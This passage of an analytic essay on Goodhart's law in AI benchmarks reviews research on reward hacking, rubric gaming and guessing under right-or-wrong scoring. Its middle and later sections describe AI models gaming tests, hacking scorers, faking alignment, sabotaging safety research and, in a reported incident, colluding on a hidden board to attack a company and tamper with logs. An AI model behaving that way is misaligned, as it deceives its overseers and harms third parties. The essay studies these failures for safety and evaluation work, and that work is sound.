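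Several of these effects often occur together, but they call for different remedies. A larger sample of tasks reduces the noise behind regressional Goodhart, but it doesn't prevent a teacher from editing the grades or an agent from editing its tests. The remedy in those cases is to remove their access.

The size of the rare errors also matters. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which optimising the measure further does not help the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. They prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the distribution of the gap between measure and goal. The top scorers may still be good if very large gaps are extremely rare, but if such gaps are more common, the top scorers may rank highly mostly because of error. A developer who has looked only at typical attempts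 knows little about that tail.

### When the score rises and quality falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how quality changes as a system optimises harder against a proxy. Asking people to judge every answer would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model, which they called the gold model, instead. They had it compare 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller proxy models on the results. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and tracked how the gold model scored its answers.

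The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. Let d be the distance that optimisation has moved the model from its starting point, defined as the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n answers and the proxy picks one. The gold score then followed

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

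where α determines the early gain and β how quickly the proxy's errors cancel it. The score peaks at d = α/2β, and at twice that distance the whole gain is gone. With invented values of 1 for α and 0.25 for β, the gold score peaks at 1.0 with about 150 answers and falls to 0.66 with 60,000, the largest number that Gao and colleagues tried. For reinforcement learning, the formula has log d in place of d inside the brackets.

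Gao and colleagues attributed the fall in the gold score mainly to extremal Goodhart. With the ordinary kinds of noise they considered, regressional Goodhart alone would make the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy score, but would not make it fall. Larger proxy models had smaller values of β, so their errors did less damage. The gold model was only a substitute for human judgement. Gao and colleagues also thought their systems were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and warned that the formulas might not hold for systems that could.

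*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in a newer form of training. For open questions, such as requests for medical advice, developers often write a rubric, a list of criteria, and have a language model judge which ones an answer meets. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps they also tested the model on a separate benchmark, where both GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded its answers. The stronger judge cost about 20 times as much, too much to grade every answer in training.

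On medical questions, both scores rose until about step 240, when the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2%. That score then fell while the training judge's score kept rising, to 72%. In a separate run on science questions, the stronger judge's score fell about 22 points from its peak of 67.5%.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 also makes mistakes, but consistent strictness would not explain the result, because it would lower the whole curve without bending it downwards. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the stronger judge's errors could have changed as the model's style changed, so they also examined the answers and the criteria that only the training judge marked as met. The answers had become more uniform and template-like, and both checks supported the explanation that the model had learned shortcuts.

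This curve is common but not inevitable. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a proxy that is always wrong by the same amount still ranks answers correctly, so using it to choose the best of many answers does no harm. Other proxies can produce an immediate decline, or a decline followed by an improvement. A developer therefore can't determine when to stop from the proxy's score or from knowing that the proxy is imperfect.

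### Why right-or-wrong scoring teaches guessing

A benchmark can teach a bad habit even if it marks every answer accurately. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all of them wrong. Researchers call such plausible falsehoods hallucinations.

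Kalai and colleagues trace some of a language model's false answers to the first stage of training, in which the model learns to imitate a large body of text. A birthday follows no pattern, so a model can't work out one that it hasn't learned. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, their theory predicts that the model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage. They argue that later training could teach the model to admit when it doesn't know, but most benchmarks give no credit for doing so.

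Suppose a system is 60% sure of an answer. If a correct answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, it can expect 0.6 points from answering and 0 from saying "I don't know". Even if it were only 1% sure, guessing would have the higher expected score. If a wrong answer instead costs 3 points, the expected score for answering at 60% confidence is

$$0.6 \times 1 - 0.4 \times 3 = -0.6$$

and the system does better to admit that it doesn't know.

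The same rule affects which systems a developer keeps. Suppose two systems each know the answers to 60 out of 100 questions. One says "I don't know" to the remaining 40, while the other guesses and gets 10 of them right. Right-or-wrong scoring gives them 60 and 70 points, so the developer keeps the one that guesses. With a penalty of 3 points for each error, they score 60 and −20, so the developer keeps the one that says "I don't know". Both scoring methods mark the answers accurately.

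Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks. Nine of them essentially score answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". They include SWE-bench, where an agent that reports it couldn't find a fix scores the same as one that submits a broken fix. The exception is WildBench, on which a language model rates answers from 1 to 10. Its instructions may still lead the model to rate an admission of ignorance lower than a fair answer that contains invented facts.

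Kalai and colleagues propose adding a confidence threshold, t, to each question. The instructions would tell the system to answer only if its confidence is above t, because an error costs t/(1 − t) points, while a correct answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. For a system with confidence p, the expected score for answering is

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. The penalty is 1 for a threshold of 50%, 3 for 75% and 9 for 90%. (The paper prints 2 for the 75% threshold, but its formula gives 3.)

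"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes changing the scoring of established benchmarks instead of adding more tests for hallucination. A developer whose model stopped guessing might do well on one new test but would lose points on nearly all the others. The paper also proposes that each benchmark's instructions state the penalty for wrong answers and how confident a model should be before it answers. One model could then adjust its behaviour and do well under both heavy and light penalties. When the penalty is hidden, a model that rarely guesses will do best if the penalty is heavy, and one that guesses often will do best if it is light.

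The argument establishes how a system that maximises its score would behave. Kalai and colleagues didn't train models under both rules, so they don't show how much of today's hallucination comes from benchmark scoring.

### Models that ignore the penalty

In later tests, telling a model about a penalty often had little effect. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers raised the penalty for errors. The models kept answering, and their average scores fell well below zero, especially on difficult benchmarks. Also telling them to use their confidence to avoid the penalty didn't fix the problem.

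The wording of the instruction also matters. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), researchers told models to decline a question if their confidence was below a stated threshold. The prompt they used for GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Qwen hardly worked on Google's Gemma 3 27B, which declined fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. They had another model write 20 paraphrases of the prompt and chose one for Gemma.

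These results fit the explanation by Kalai and colleagues. A model that has learned to guess may keep guessing after the rules change. But a model that estimates its confidence poorly, or fails to infer what the penalty implies, could do the same. The results still suggest that adding a sentence to the prompt won't be enough. If the remedy works, it will probably be because developers train and select models on the new scores.

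A benchmark with stated thresholds would also measure how well a model responds to the particular wording, so an evaluator who wants to compare models' caution should try several phrasings. Otherwise a model like Gemma could appear reckless because of how the prompt was phrased.

### Two systems that rewrite their own code

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that rewrites its own code. The system keeps an archive of agents and in each round picks one as a parent, favouring those with high benchmark scores and few descendants. The parent reads the logs of its own benchmark attempts, proposes a new feature and adds it to its code to produce a new agent. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

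The best agent's pass rate on SWE-bench Verified rose from 20% to 50% over 80 rounds. Scores on the benchmark affected which agents had descendants, and each parent got ideas for what to change from the benchmark's logs. The improvements included better tools for editing code and better handling of long inputs, both useful for repairing software. Zhang and colleagues assume that an agent that is better at coding tasks will also be better at rewriting itself, since that is a coding task too.

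Zhang and colleagues also applied the system to hallucination. One agent scored highly on the measure of hallucination without solving the problem. A count of detected hallucinations can fall because an agent has stopped inventing things or because the detector no longer picks up the inventions. Selection on the count favours both kinds of agent equally. A person may be able to tell the two apart by reading the changes to the code, which they kept traceable as a safety precaution.

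*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system that more carefully controls what each of its parts can see. It has two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent improves a piece of code, such as a program that trains a model, and sees a public score for each attempt. When its budget runs out, it submits one solution, which the system grades on private data. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent's code, and the system keeps the rewrite only if the average private grade improves. A research agent would therefore gain nothing from a trick that raised its public score but failed on the private data.

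AIDE² tried 99 rewrites in eight days and accepted seven. The average private grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. The outer agent could see these grades, so the gain might partly reflect repeated use of the same tasks. But the final research agent also improved on four benchmarks that were not used for selection.

Srikanth and colleagues then tested for reward hacking on a different kind of task, writing kernels (small programs that do calculations on a graphics processor). The agent saw how fast each kernel ran on its own. The researchers then put the kernel into a program that trains a neural network and measured the speed again. They counted it as reward hacking if the kernel was more than 2% faster on its own but either lost over half of that speedup in the training program or crashed there.

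The rate of reward hacking fell from 55% for the original agent to 32% for the final one. Weco AI, the company behind the study, had developed another agent over two years, and its rate was 39%. Nobody had selected AIDE² for low reward hacking on these tasks.

The study doesn't establish what caused the fall. Among other changes, AIDE² had altered how the research agent searched for solutions, shortened its prompts and added a reminder that private data would decide the final score. Srikanth and colleagues say they can't tell which rewrites were responsible. The comparison also has no system selected on the public score, so it doesn't show that keeping the signals separate caused the fall. A more skilled agent might write kernels that work in more settings, which would lower the rate even if the agent were just as likely to exploit a test.

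The sample is also small, with only 38 pairs of a kernel and a training program, so the rates correspond to about 21 cases at the start and 12 at the end. The fall is large enough to be worth testing again, but the final agent's lead over Weco's own agent is only about three cases.

In one case, a private scoring script crashed on all its test cases whenever one failed, and a rewrite of the research agent included a patch. Srikanth and colleagues present the patch as a repair, and it may well have made the grades more accurate. But an agent that can repair its own scoring can also corrupt it, so this part of the benchmark was not fully external.

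### Rewards, omissions, penalties and visibility

A reward shapes behaviour most strongly when the same shortcut always earns it. Many rubrics include a general criterion such as "well-organized", which a model can meet on every question by opening with a tidy bulleted summary. Yang and colleagues randomly left out about 30% or 50% of the criteria at each training step, so that no single shortcut would always work. On the science questions, the final score from the stronger judge was about 53%, compared with 46% for ordinary training. But the 53% was still 16 to 18 points below the peak, so leaving out criteria only slowed the decline. A developer with access to the stronger judge would have done better to stop training at around step 200.

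What a benchmark leaves out also affects behaviour. The kernel test did not measure how a kernel performed inside a larger program, so the agent had no reason to preserve that performance. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* describes a revised prompt that raised the measured agreement between a system's explanations and the reference explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% by making the system copy the references' vocabulary. The measure gave credit for similar wording whether or not the explanation helped to find defects, and the system got no better at identifying them.

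A penalty discourages the error it targets, but it can also discourage useful attempts. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 3, a learner that is right 30% of the time loses 1.8 points per answer on average, while "I don't know" scores 0. Training could teach it to stop answering before it has improved, leaving no correct attempts to reinforce. A prompt in *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) deducts 100 points for a wrong answer, so even a system that is 98% sure should decline. That may be the right rule for a drug dose, but it would make a system for drafting ideas nearly useless. A developer might therefore start with a small penalty and raise it as the learner improves.

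The information a learner can access determines which shortcuts it can find. An agent that reads its test logs can use them to fix real faults or to fit the tests more closely. Keeping a second measure out of its reach makes fitting the tests less rewarding. *STAR-GRPO* (2026) uses one judge with a rubric to set the reward and another without the rubric to decide how far to trust that reward. Compared with ordinary training, this method raised an independent judge's score from 0.271 to 0.317 and lowered the rubric score from 0.564 to 0.549. A developer who chose between the two models by rubric score would have kept the one that the independent judge rated lower.

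## Whether systems come to pursue the score itself

A system can learn to take shortcuts without pursuing the score itself. Suppose the code-repair agent in the earlier example has learned to print the output that a weak test expects. If it does this on other repair tasks but behaves well elsewhere, training has changed a habit. Training may also have changed its disposition, so that it behaves worse in unrelated work, for example by hiding a loss when it keeps a company's accounts. Or the agent may have become a reward-seeker, which has beliefs about its grader and does whatever it believes the grader rewards.

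Reward-seeking is hard to detect because it often produces good behaviour. A reward-seeking agent will write genuine fixes if it believes that its tests are sound and that someone will read its code. Only a change in the grading would reveal that it had been pursuing the score.

These claims need different evidence. To show a changed habit, researchers can train two copies of a model on the same tasks, one with exploitable tests and one with repaired tests, and compare them on new tasks of the same kind. To show a changed disposition, they have to compare the copies on tasks where the learned exploit is useless. Neither comparison can establish reward-seeking, because a habit and an aim can lead to the same action. To establish reward-seeking, researchers need to change what a model believes about its grader while keeping the task the same, and see whether its behaviour changes with the belief.

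The evidence for changed habits is the strongest. Models learned shortcuts from rubrics, and *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and Tafveez, 2026) found that they can also learn to cheat from very little exposure. In its environment, a model could either solve a mathematics problem or manipulate the code that tested its answer. A model learned to cheat when just 1% of the examples it was first trained to imitate contained cheating. Reinforcement learning then made the cheating more common and spread it beyond the original kind of problem.

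### Turner's argument

*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues that reinforcement learning will probably not make reward the main thing an agent wants. Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably chooses getting the reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting the reward. The essay covers model-free policy gradient methods, which make rewarded actions more likely but don't have the agent predict rewards in order to plan.

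Turner starts from what a reward does during training. Suppose someone presses a button whenever a robot puts litter in a bin. Each press triggers an update that strengthens the computations that produced the action. Those computations dealt with litter, bins and arm movement, not the button, so the update makes the robot better at noticing and moving litter without giving it any interest in the button.

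Turner disputes the objection that training should produce agents that want reward because it selects the agents that get the most reward. Evolution, Turner replies, selected for genetic fitness without producing creatures that pursue it as a goal. Selection for reward also selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent earns a reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then agents that want reward, the goal or red objects will all score the same.

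The robot may later learn what the button does. If it already aims to clear up litter, it has a reason to leave the button alone, because pressing it would train the robot to press buttons instead. This holds only if the aim of clearing litter formed first. A robot that hit the button by accident early in training could learn to hit it again, so Turner advises keeping the button out of reach until the robot can understand the effect of pressing it. He also expects capable agents to have some weaker values about reward.

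### Systems that can model their own scoring

One reply is that many systems fall outside the essay's scope. AlphaZero, for example, is designed to choose moves by searching for those with a high predicted score. That does little harm in chess, but an agent that plans the same way with access to a computer could find ways to raise its score by deceiving or altering the grader.

A second reply starts from Turner's own account of reinforcement. Training could not strengthen thoughts about reward in his robot, because it had none. But a language model has already been trained on text about tests, graders and reinforcement learning before its training on rewards begins. If the model sometimes works out what a test will check, and those attempts pass more often, training will strengthen that kind of reasoning. Turner wrote in 2022 that he had not yet tried to analyse what starting from a language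 model would change.

He also saw that training on a broad set of tasks might reinforce thinking about reward more often than knowledge of a single task, such as how to solve mazes, because thinking about reward can help with many different tasks. But careful work also helps on all those tasks, and an agent that just tries to do each one well earns the same reward.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) suggests how a model might come to pursue the score itself. A score compresses many qualities into one number, so a valid proof and a convincing fabrication can receive the same mark. If the fabrication takes less work, training favours it. After enough such cases, the paper argues, a model learns to treat the evaluator as an object separate from the task. This is a hypothesis for organising the evidence, and the survey does not establish how often it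 happens.

Turner's argument shows that training a system on reward does not necessarily make it want reward. Experiments have to settle whether a particular system has come to seek it.

### When reward hacking spreads

The best-known evidence of a changed disposition comes from *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025), a study from the AI company Anthropic. The researchers trained models on coding tasks from Anthropic's real training environments, which contained tests that a model could pass by using tricks. Some models read about these tricks in the prompt, and others learned about them earlier from synthetic documents, which are invented articles and papers written to look like ordinary training text.

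After the models had learned to hack, MacDiarmid and colleagues tested them in other settings. The models cooperated with malicious people, reasoned about harmful goals, sabotaged safety research and pretended to share their developer's aims. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour leads to much broader bad behaviour.

*School of Reward Hacks* (Taylor and colleagues, 2025) found a similar result in models trained by imitation. The models learned from written conversations in which an assistant gamed the scoring of simple tasks, many of them unrelated to computers. They then hacked unfamiliar tasks, including more realistic ones, and some also became misaligned in other ways. Because the researchers supplied the examples, the study is weaker evidence about what a system will learn from tricks it discovers for itself.

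MacDiarmid and colleagues also found that when the training prompt said hacking was acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting, the models still learned to hack but did not become broadly misaligned. The reward was the same with and without this prompt, so the scoring rule alone can't explain the difference. A plausible explanation is that a model that hacks with permission is practicing what the prompt allows rather than defying its developer's wishes.

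### Replications with open models

Two groups repeated the work in 2026 with models that anyone can download. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, trained four models on programming problems with exploitable tests. In one version, the prompt described how to exploit the tests and told the models not to do it. All four learned to hack in most of the settings tried.

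The broader misalignment was much less consistent. Golechha and colleagues averaged the rate of bad behaviour over six tests. The four runs that learned to hack after training on synthetic documents scored between 5.7% and 12.8%. In the highest-scoring run, 10.8 of the 12.8 percentage points came from a single test, in which the model could gain influence by framing a colleague for breaking the law. It did so 65% of the time, and a second run of the same model did so 39% of the time. Two other models never learned to hack from the documents.

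Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, got a clearer result with Meta's Llama-3.3-70B. They trained copies of the model on 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests, so a correct program would fail, and trained other copies on a version that the model could not exploit. They combined ten measures of misalignment into one score. The copies that learned to hack scored between 0.25 and 0.36. With an inoculation prompt, the models scored about the same as those that had never learned to hack. Golechha and colleagues had found no measurable benefit from such prompts, so the remedy may depend on the model or the training environment.

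Jose and Stastny then asked whether a developer could give the model the reassuring description in advance. They trained it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented hacking as a way to help developers find and fix weaknesses. The model came to speak well of hacking, defend it in debates and approve of its own hacked answers. But after reinforcement learning, its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, and every run was worse than every run without the documents. The documents had already raised one of the ten measures before reinforcement learning began, but the difference remained when Jose and Stastny left that measure out.

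They attribute this to an existing association between hacking and bad character, which the documents were meant to override. In a separate test, documents that created a new association, between hacking and particular ethical views, did steer the model towards those views after it learned to hack. The experiment used one model and only four or five runs per condition. Still, it shows that a model's stated opinion of hacking can be a poor predictor of how training on hackable tasks will change it.

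### Misalignment that ordinary tests miss

Even a successful inoculation may leave some misalignment behind. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that models can pass standard tests and still behave badly when a question resembles their training. In one experiment, they trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers when asked how to make money quickly, but 4.3% of its answers were misaligned when the question specified the maritime industry.

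They found the same problem with inoculation. They trained GPT-4.1 on false trivia answers that it had written itself, under a prompt that asked for false answers. The model later behaved well on general questions with no prompt, but when they restored the training prompt, 11.6% of its answers were misaligned. The rate was 21.6% when another model had written the false answers.

These models learned by imitation, so the rates may not carry over to reinforcement learning. Dubiński and colleagues also consider inoculation worth using, because it often removes misalignment in ordinary settings. But a developer who tests a model only on unrelated questions could miss misalignment that appears when a task resembles the benchmark.

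### Measuring sensitivity to the grader

Researchers have also looked for reward-seeking directly. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) examined versions of its o3 model saved during reinforcement learning, before any safety training. On alignment tests, the share of attempts in which the model said it was facing such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. The model also reasoned more about rewards and possible hidden tests, and sometimes searched its surroundings for a grader.

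This happened with very little successful reward hacking in training. OpenAI found no misaligned behaviour on some of the tests used by MacDiarmid and colleagues, so a system can pay more attention to its grader without becoming broadly misaligned. It can also pay attention to its grader without aiming for a high score, just as a learner driver may notice the examiner's clipboard and drive as usual.

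Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, tested whether the grader makes a difference to what a model does. Their accompanying paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), defines reward-seeking by how far behaviour depends on beliefs about the grader's preferences. The basic test uses two interchangeable ways of writing a loop in the programming language Python, a "for-loop" and a shorter form named a "list comprehension":

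1. The researchers make two copies of a model.
2. One copy trains on synthetic documents in which the grader rewards comprehensions and the developer prefers for-loops. The other copy trains on documents with these preferences reversed.
3. Both copies do the same programming tasks, and the researchers count how often each uses comprehensions.

If r₁ is the rate for the copy whose grader rewards comprehensions, and r₂ the rate for the other copy, then

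$$\text{grader gap} = r_1 - r_2$$

If the rates are 80% and 30%, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favour. A model that ignored both preferences would have a gap of zero, and one that followed the developer would have a negative gap. The developer's opposing preference matters because a model given information only about the grader might infer users wanted comprehensions too.

The grader gap tended to grow during o3's reinforcement learning, while the gaps between other authorities, such as users and the developer, stayed comparatively flat and near zero. Højmark and colleagues found the same dependence on the grader in tests of honesty. In one, a model promises a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then needs that tool to finish the job. A late version of o3's honesty depended much more on what it believed the grader rewarded than an early version's did.

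To check the measure, they applied it to two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to reward-hack. The gap rose from 33 to 86 points for gpt-oss-120b but changed far less for Kimi K2.5, a weaker hacker. Both models had shown almost no change on tests of broader misalignment, so training on hackable tasks can increase reward-seeking without changing a model's general character.

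Højmark and colleagues also stress that hacking and reward-seeking can occur separately. A model may skip difficult tests out of habit without representing a grader, and a reward-seeker may never hack if it believes that honest work earns more reward.

These results are the best evidence so far that reinforcement learning can make a language model follow its grader, but they are weaker evidence for the agent Turner had in mind. The model gives up nothing by choosing one kind of loop over another, whereas Turner's reward optimizer reliably gives up the task. In the closest example, a version of a model from late in training was asked for an odd number, along with stray text about a grader that rewarded even ones, and it answered 4. One such answer does not establish a reliable preference, and a model that values reward for its own sake could show the same grader gap as one that uses reward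 to protect another aim.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was running agents on ExploitGym, an evaluation of hacking skill. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated exchanged messages on an unapproved shared board. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

Two METR staff members and a Redwood researcher on contract to METR spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' actions. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, judged that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked, not to steal the answers. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) reports that within four hours the agents found a general way to cheat. They then worked together for days to make the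 scorer accept such cheats, and some of that effort went into trying to tamper with logs.

Agents that seek reward might well spend days researching a scorer, which a fixed habit of cheating would not explain. But an agent that wanted only to finish its assignment could have done the same, because the scorer decided whether the assignment counted as finished. The setting was also an evaluation of hacking skill, which encourages agents to treat any obstacle as something to break into.

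The 700 participants are weaker evidence than 700 independent cases would be, because the agents read one another's messages and a few agents' theory about the scorer could have spread to hundreds. At least one agent judged the activity malicious and did not take part.

The records can also be false or incomplete. According to *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, an account of METR's report by the software company noze, 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed. Even a genuine transcript may not reveal a motive. OpenAI could not tell from o3's written reasoning why the model had taken misaligned actions in tests. OpenAI also redacted parts of the METR report, although the investigators say they noted every redaction important to their conclusions.

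The judgement by Wijk and colleagues is therefore a reasonable reading of what the agents wrote and did, but it doesn't measure their goals. Researchers could test it by rerunning the evaluation in a secure copy, giving some agents convincing evidence that their scores counted and others that nobody would score the run, and comparing how much effort each group put into probing the scorer. If the second group stopped probing, that would point to reward-seeking. If it continued, a general habit of breaking into things would be the better explanation.

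The incident also doesn't show what the agents had learned from earlier benchmarks. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators of such incidents to check whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour. Without that information, nobody can tell whether these agents learned to attack scorers from a flawed reward or were prompted to by the evaluation itself.

### Choosing a benchmark by how systems pass it

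The values a system acquires depend on how it earns its score as well as on what the benchmark measures. Two sets of programming tasks can have the same instructions and give the same reward for a pass, yet teach different things. If only one set has tests that a model can pass without fixing the code, that set may reinforce deception while the other reinforces careful repair. Developers can't see this difference in the scores, so they have to read a sample of the successful attempts.

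Exploitable tests are common. Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, asked three leading models to cheat on 1,860 tasks from five benchmarks, and the models succeeded on 22% of them. They also had other models find and repair such flaws, which made cheating much less successful but hardly changed the rate of honest solutions.

Repairing the tests is a better first step than changing the prompt. If the prompt forbids hacking but training still rewards it, the model learns that disobedience works. Permitting hacking in the prompt can limit the effect on the model's other behaviour, but the model still learns to hack. Permission is most useful when the developer suspects the tests have flaws but can't find them. After training, the developer should test the model on unrelated work and on harmless questions that look like the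 training tasks, since misalignment may appear only on the latter.

Keeping test items secret protects less against reward-seeking than against overfitting, because a system can form beliefs about what a hidden grader rewards without seeing any items. o3 did this when it reasoned about possible hidden tests. Training on many benchmarks that share one style of grading may make such beliefs more useful to the system. Højmark and colleagues recommend checking for reward-seeking in versions saved during training, before safety training makes a reward-seeker and a well-intentioned model look alike.

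The problem is worst for benchmarks meant to measure values. An honest system will do well on a test of honesty, but so will a reward-seeker that believes the grader rewards honesty. A developer who selects systems by their scores on that test could keep either one. To tell them apart, the developer would have to change what the systems believe about the grading.

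## Whose values a benchmark contains

Tests of honesty are openly about values, but even a coding benchmark contains value judgements. Someone decides which tasks to include, which answers are right, how heavily to penalise each kind of error and how to combine the results. These decisions, which often go unstated, shape every self-learning system that trains on the benchmark.

### Tasks, labels and the cost of an error

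The choice of tasks determines whose needs a system learns to meet. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) reviews about 110 publications that criticise benchmarks. One of them compared medical benchmarks with what clinicians wanted from AI and found that most did not address those needs. The tasks that clinicians requested most urgently had no benchmark. A developer who trained a medical system on the existing benchmarks would mostly improve it at tasks other than the ones clinicians wanted help with.

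*The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) cites an analysis of 20 question-answering benchmarks, several of which had a disproportionate number of questions about men and Western places. Collecting data about other regions costs money and would not raise a model's score on these tests, so developers have little reason to do it.

Labels depend on someone's judgement too. One study in the review by Eriksson and colleagues found that four fairness benchmarks did not clearly define terms such as "stereotype" and "offensive language", so the annotators, who label the examples, have to rely on their own definitions. Stricter instructions would move the decision to whoever writes them. Branford and Kraft point out that annotators often work under close supervision and depend on the income, so their labels tend to reflect what the client wants.

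Combining the labels adds another judgement. Suppose nine annotators find a joke harmless and a tenth, who belongs to the group it mocks, finds it degrading. A majority vote labels the joke harmless, and the benchmark does not record the disagreement.

The choice of metric determines how much each kind of error counts. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 patients have a disease. One system labels everyone healthy, so it finds none of the cases but is right 99% of the time. Another finds nine of the ten cases but also raises 50 false alarms, so it is right 94.9% of the time. A developer who selects by accuracy will choose the first system.

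Suppose one diagnostic system misses 10 cases and raises no false alarms, while a second misses one case and raises 50 false alarms. If a missed case is as bad as c false alarms, the first system's errors are as bad as 10c false alarms and the second's are as bad as c + 50. The second system is better whenever c is more than about 5.6. Doctors can measure how often each error occurs and what happens to the patients, but they still have to decide how many healthy people it is acceptable to frighten to avoid missing one illness.

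Eriksson and colleagues collected only work that mainly criticises benchmarks, so their review shows which problems researchers have found but not how common they are.

### Weighting coding against honesty

Suppose system A scores 90 on coding and 60 on honesty, while system B scores 75 and 80. If w is the share of the total weight that coding gets, A leads when

$$90w + 60(1-w) > 75w + 80(1-w)$$

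which means that w must be greater than 4/7, or about 57%. With equal weights, B leads by 77.5 to 75. If coding gets 60%, A leads by 78 to 77. Neither system has changed, and both tests may be perfectly accurate.

Equal weights are no more neutral than any others, because their effect depends on the scale of each test. If coding gets 55% of the weight, B leads 77.25 to 76.5. Suppose the benchmark's designer then rescales both tests so that the worse system gets 0 and the better one 100, a common way to make scores comparable. A now has 100 on coding and 0 on the other test, B has the reverse, and A leads 55 to 45.

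When a system trains on the total score, the weights also determine how many points on one measure can make up for a loss on another. If coding gets 80% of the weight and honesty 20%, one point of coding offsets four points of honesty. A change that adds one point of coding and removes three of honesty raises the total by 0.2, so the system keeps it. Ten such changes raise coding by 10 points and lower honesty by 30.

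The developer could prevent this by requiring an honesty score of at least 70, which would also exclude A from the start. But someone has to choose that minimum, and above it the exchange rate applies again.

### When people disagree about which system is better

A developer who doesn't want to choose the weights could let people vote on whole systems. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe compare three versions, P, Q and R. Ana ranks them P, Q, R; Ben ranks them Q, R, P; and Chloe ranks them R, P, Q.

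Ana and Chloe prefer P to Q, Ana and Ben prefer Q to R, and Ben and Chloe prefer R to P. Each person has a consistent ranking, but the majority's preferences form a cycle. A self-improving system that adopts any change a majority prefers could go from P to R, then to Q, then back to P, and record each step as an improvement.

The system could even get worse in everyone's opinion. If Ana, Ben and Chloe all rank another version, S, immediately below R, then a majority prefers Q to R, P to Q, and S to P. Majority votes can therefore move the system from R to Q, then to P, then to S, although all three people think S is worse than R.

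The economist Kenneth Arrow showed that no other voting method removes the difficulty entirely. *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) describes his theorem as a trade-off that forces people to give up some of the properties they want from a voting method. Suppose a method must turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into one overall ranking without cycles. With two or more voters, no such method can meet all three of these conditions:

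- If everyone ranks one option above another, the overall ranking does too.
- The overall order of two options depends only on how people rank those two, so adding or removing another option makes no difference.
- No single voter's ranking always decides the result.

Majority voting fails because it can produce a cycle. Averaging people's ranks always produces an overall ranking, but it breaks the second condition, which is why adding two weak models reversed the order of models A and B in the earlier example.

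*Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Guanhua Zhang and Moritz Hardt, 2024) applies the theorem to benchmarks by treating tasks as voters and models as candidates. A benchmark that combines rankings from several tasks then faces Arrow's trade-off, but one that averages scores does not, because scores also measure how far apart the models are. The designer who averages scores still has to decide how many points on one task are worth a point on another, as in the example of coding and honesty.

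Zhang and Hardt also studied seven existing benchmarks that combine scores and eleven that combine rankings. The more the order of the models differed from task to task, the more easily trivial changes altered the overall ranking. A designer who adds varied tasks to represent more people's concerns therefore makes the overall ranking less stable. If the models rank the same on every task, the overall ranking is stable, but most of the tasks add little information.

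Arrow's theorem concerns methods that must work for every possible set of rankings, so its result can be avoided when the possible rankings are limited. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) draws on research into sets of rankings that cannot produce a cycle. Suppose people disagree only about how cautious an assistant should be, and each person prefers versions closer to their own ideal. With a cautious, a moderate and a bold version, a cycle would require someone to rank the moderate one last, which nobody would do. A vote among an odd number of people then has a clear winner. This helps little when people disagree about several qualities at once, as they do about coding and honesty.

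A developer can also publish each score separately and let readers apply their own weights. That works for announcing results, but training on the scores still requires trading one quality off against another.

### Weights from the people affected

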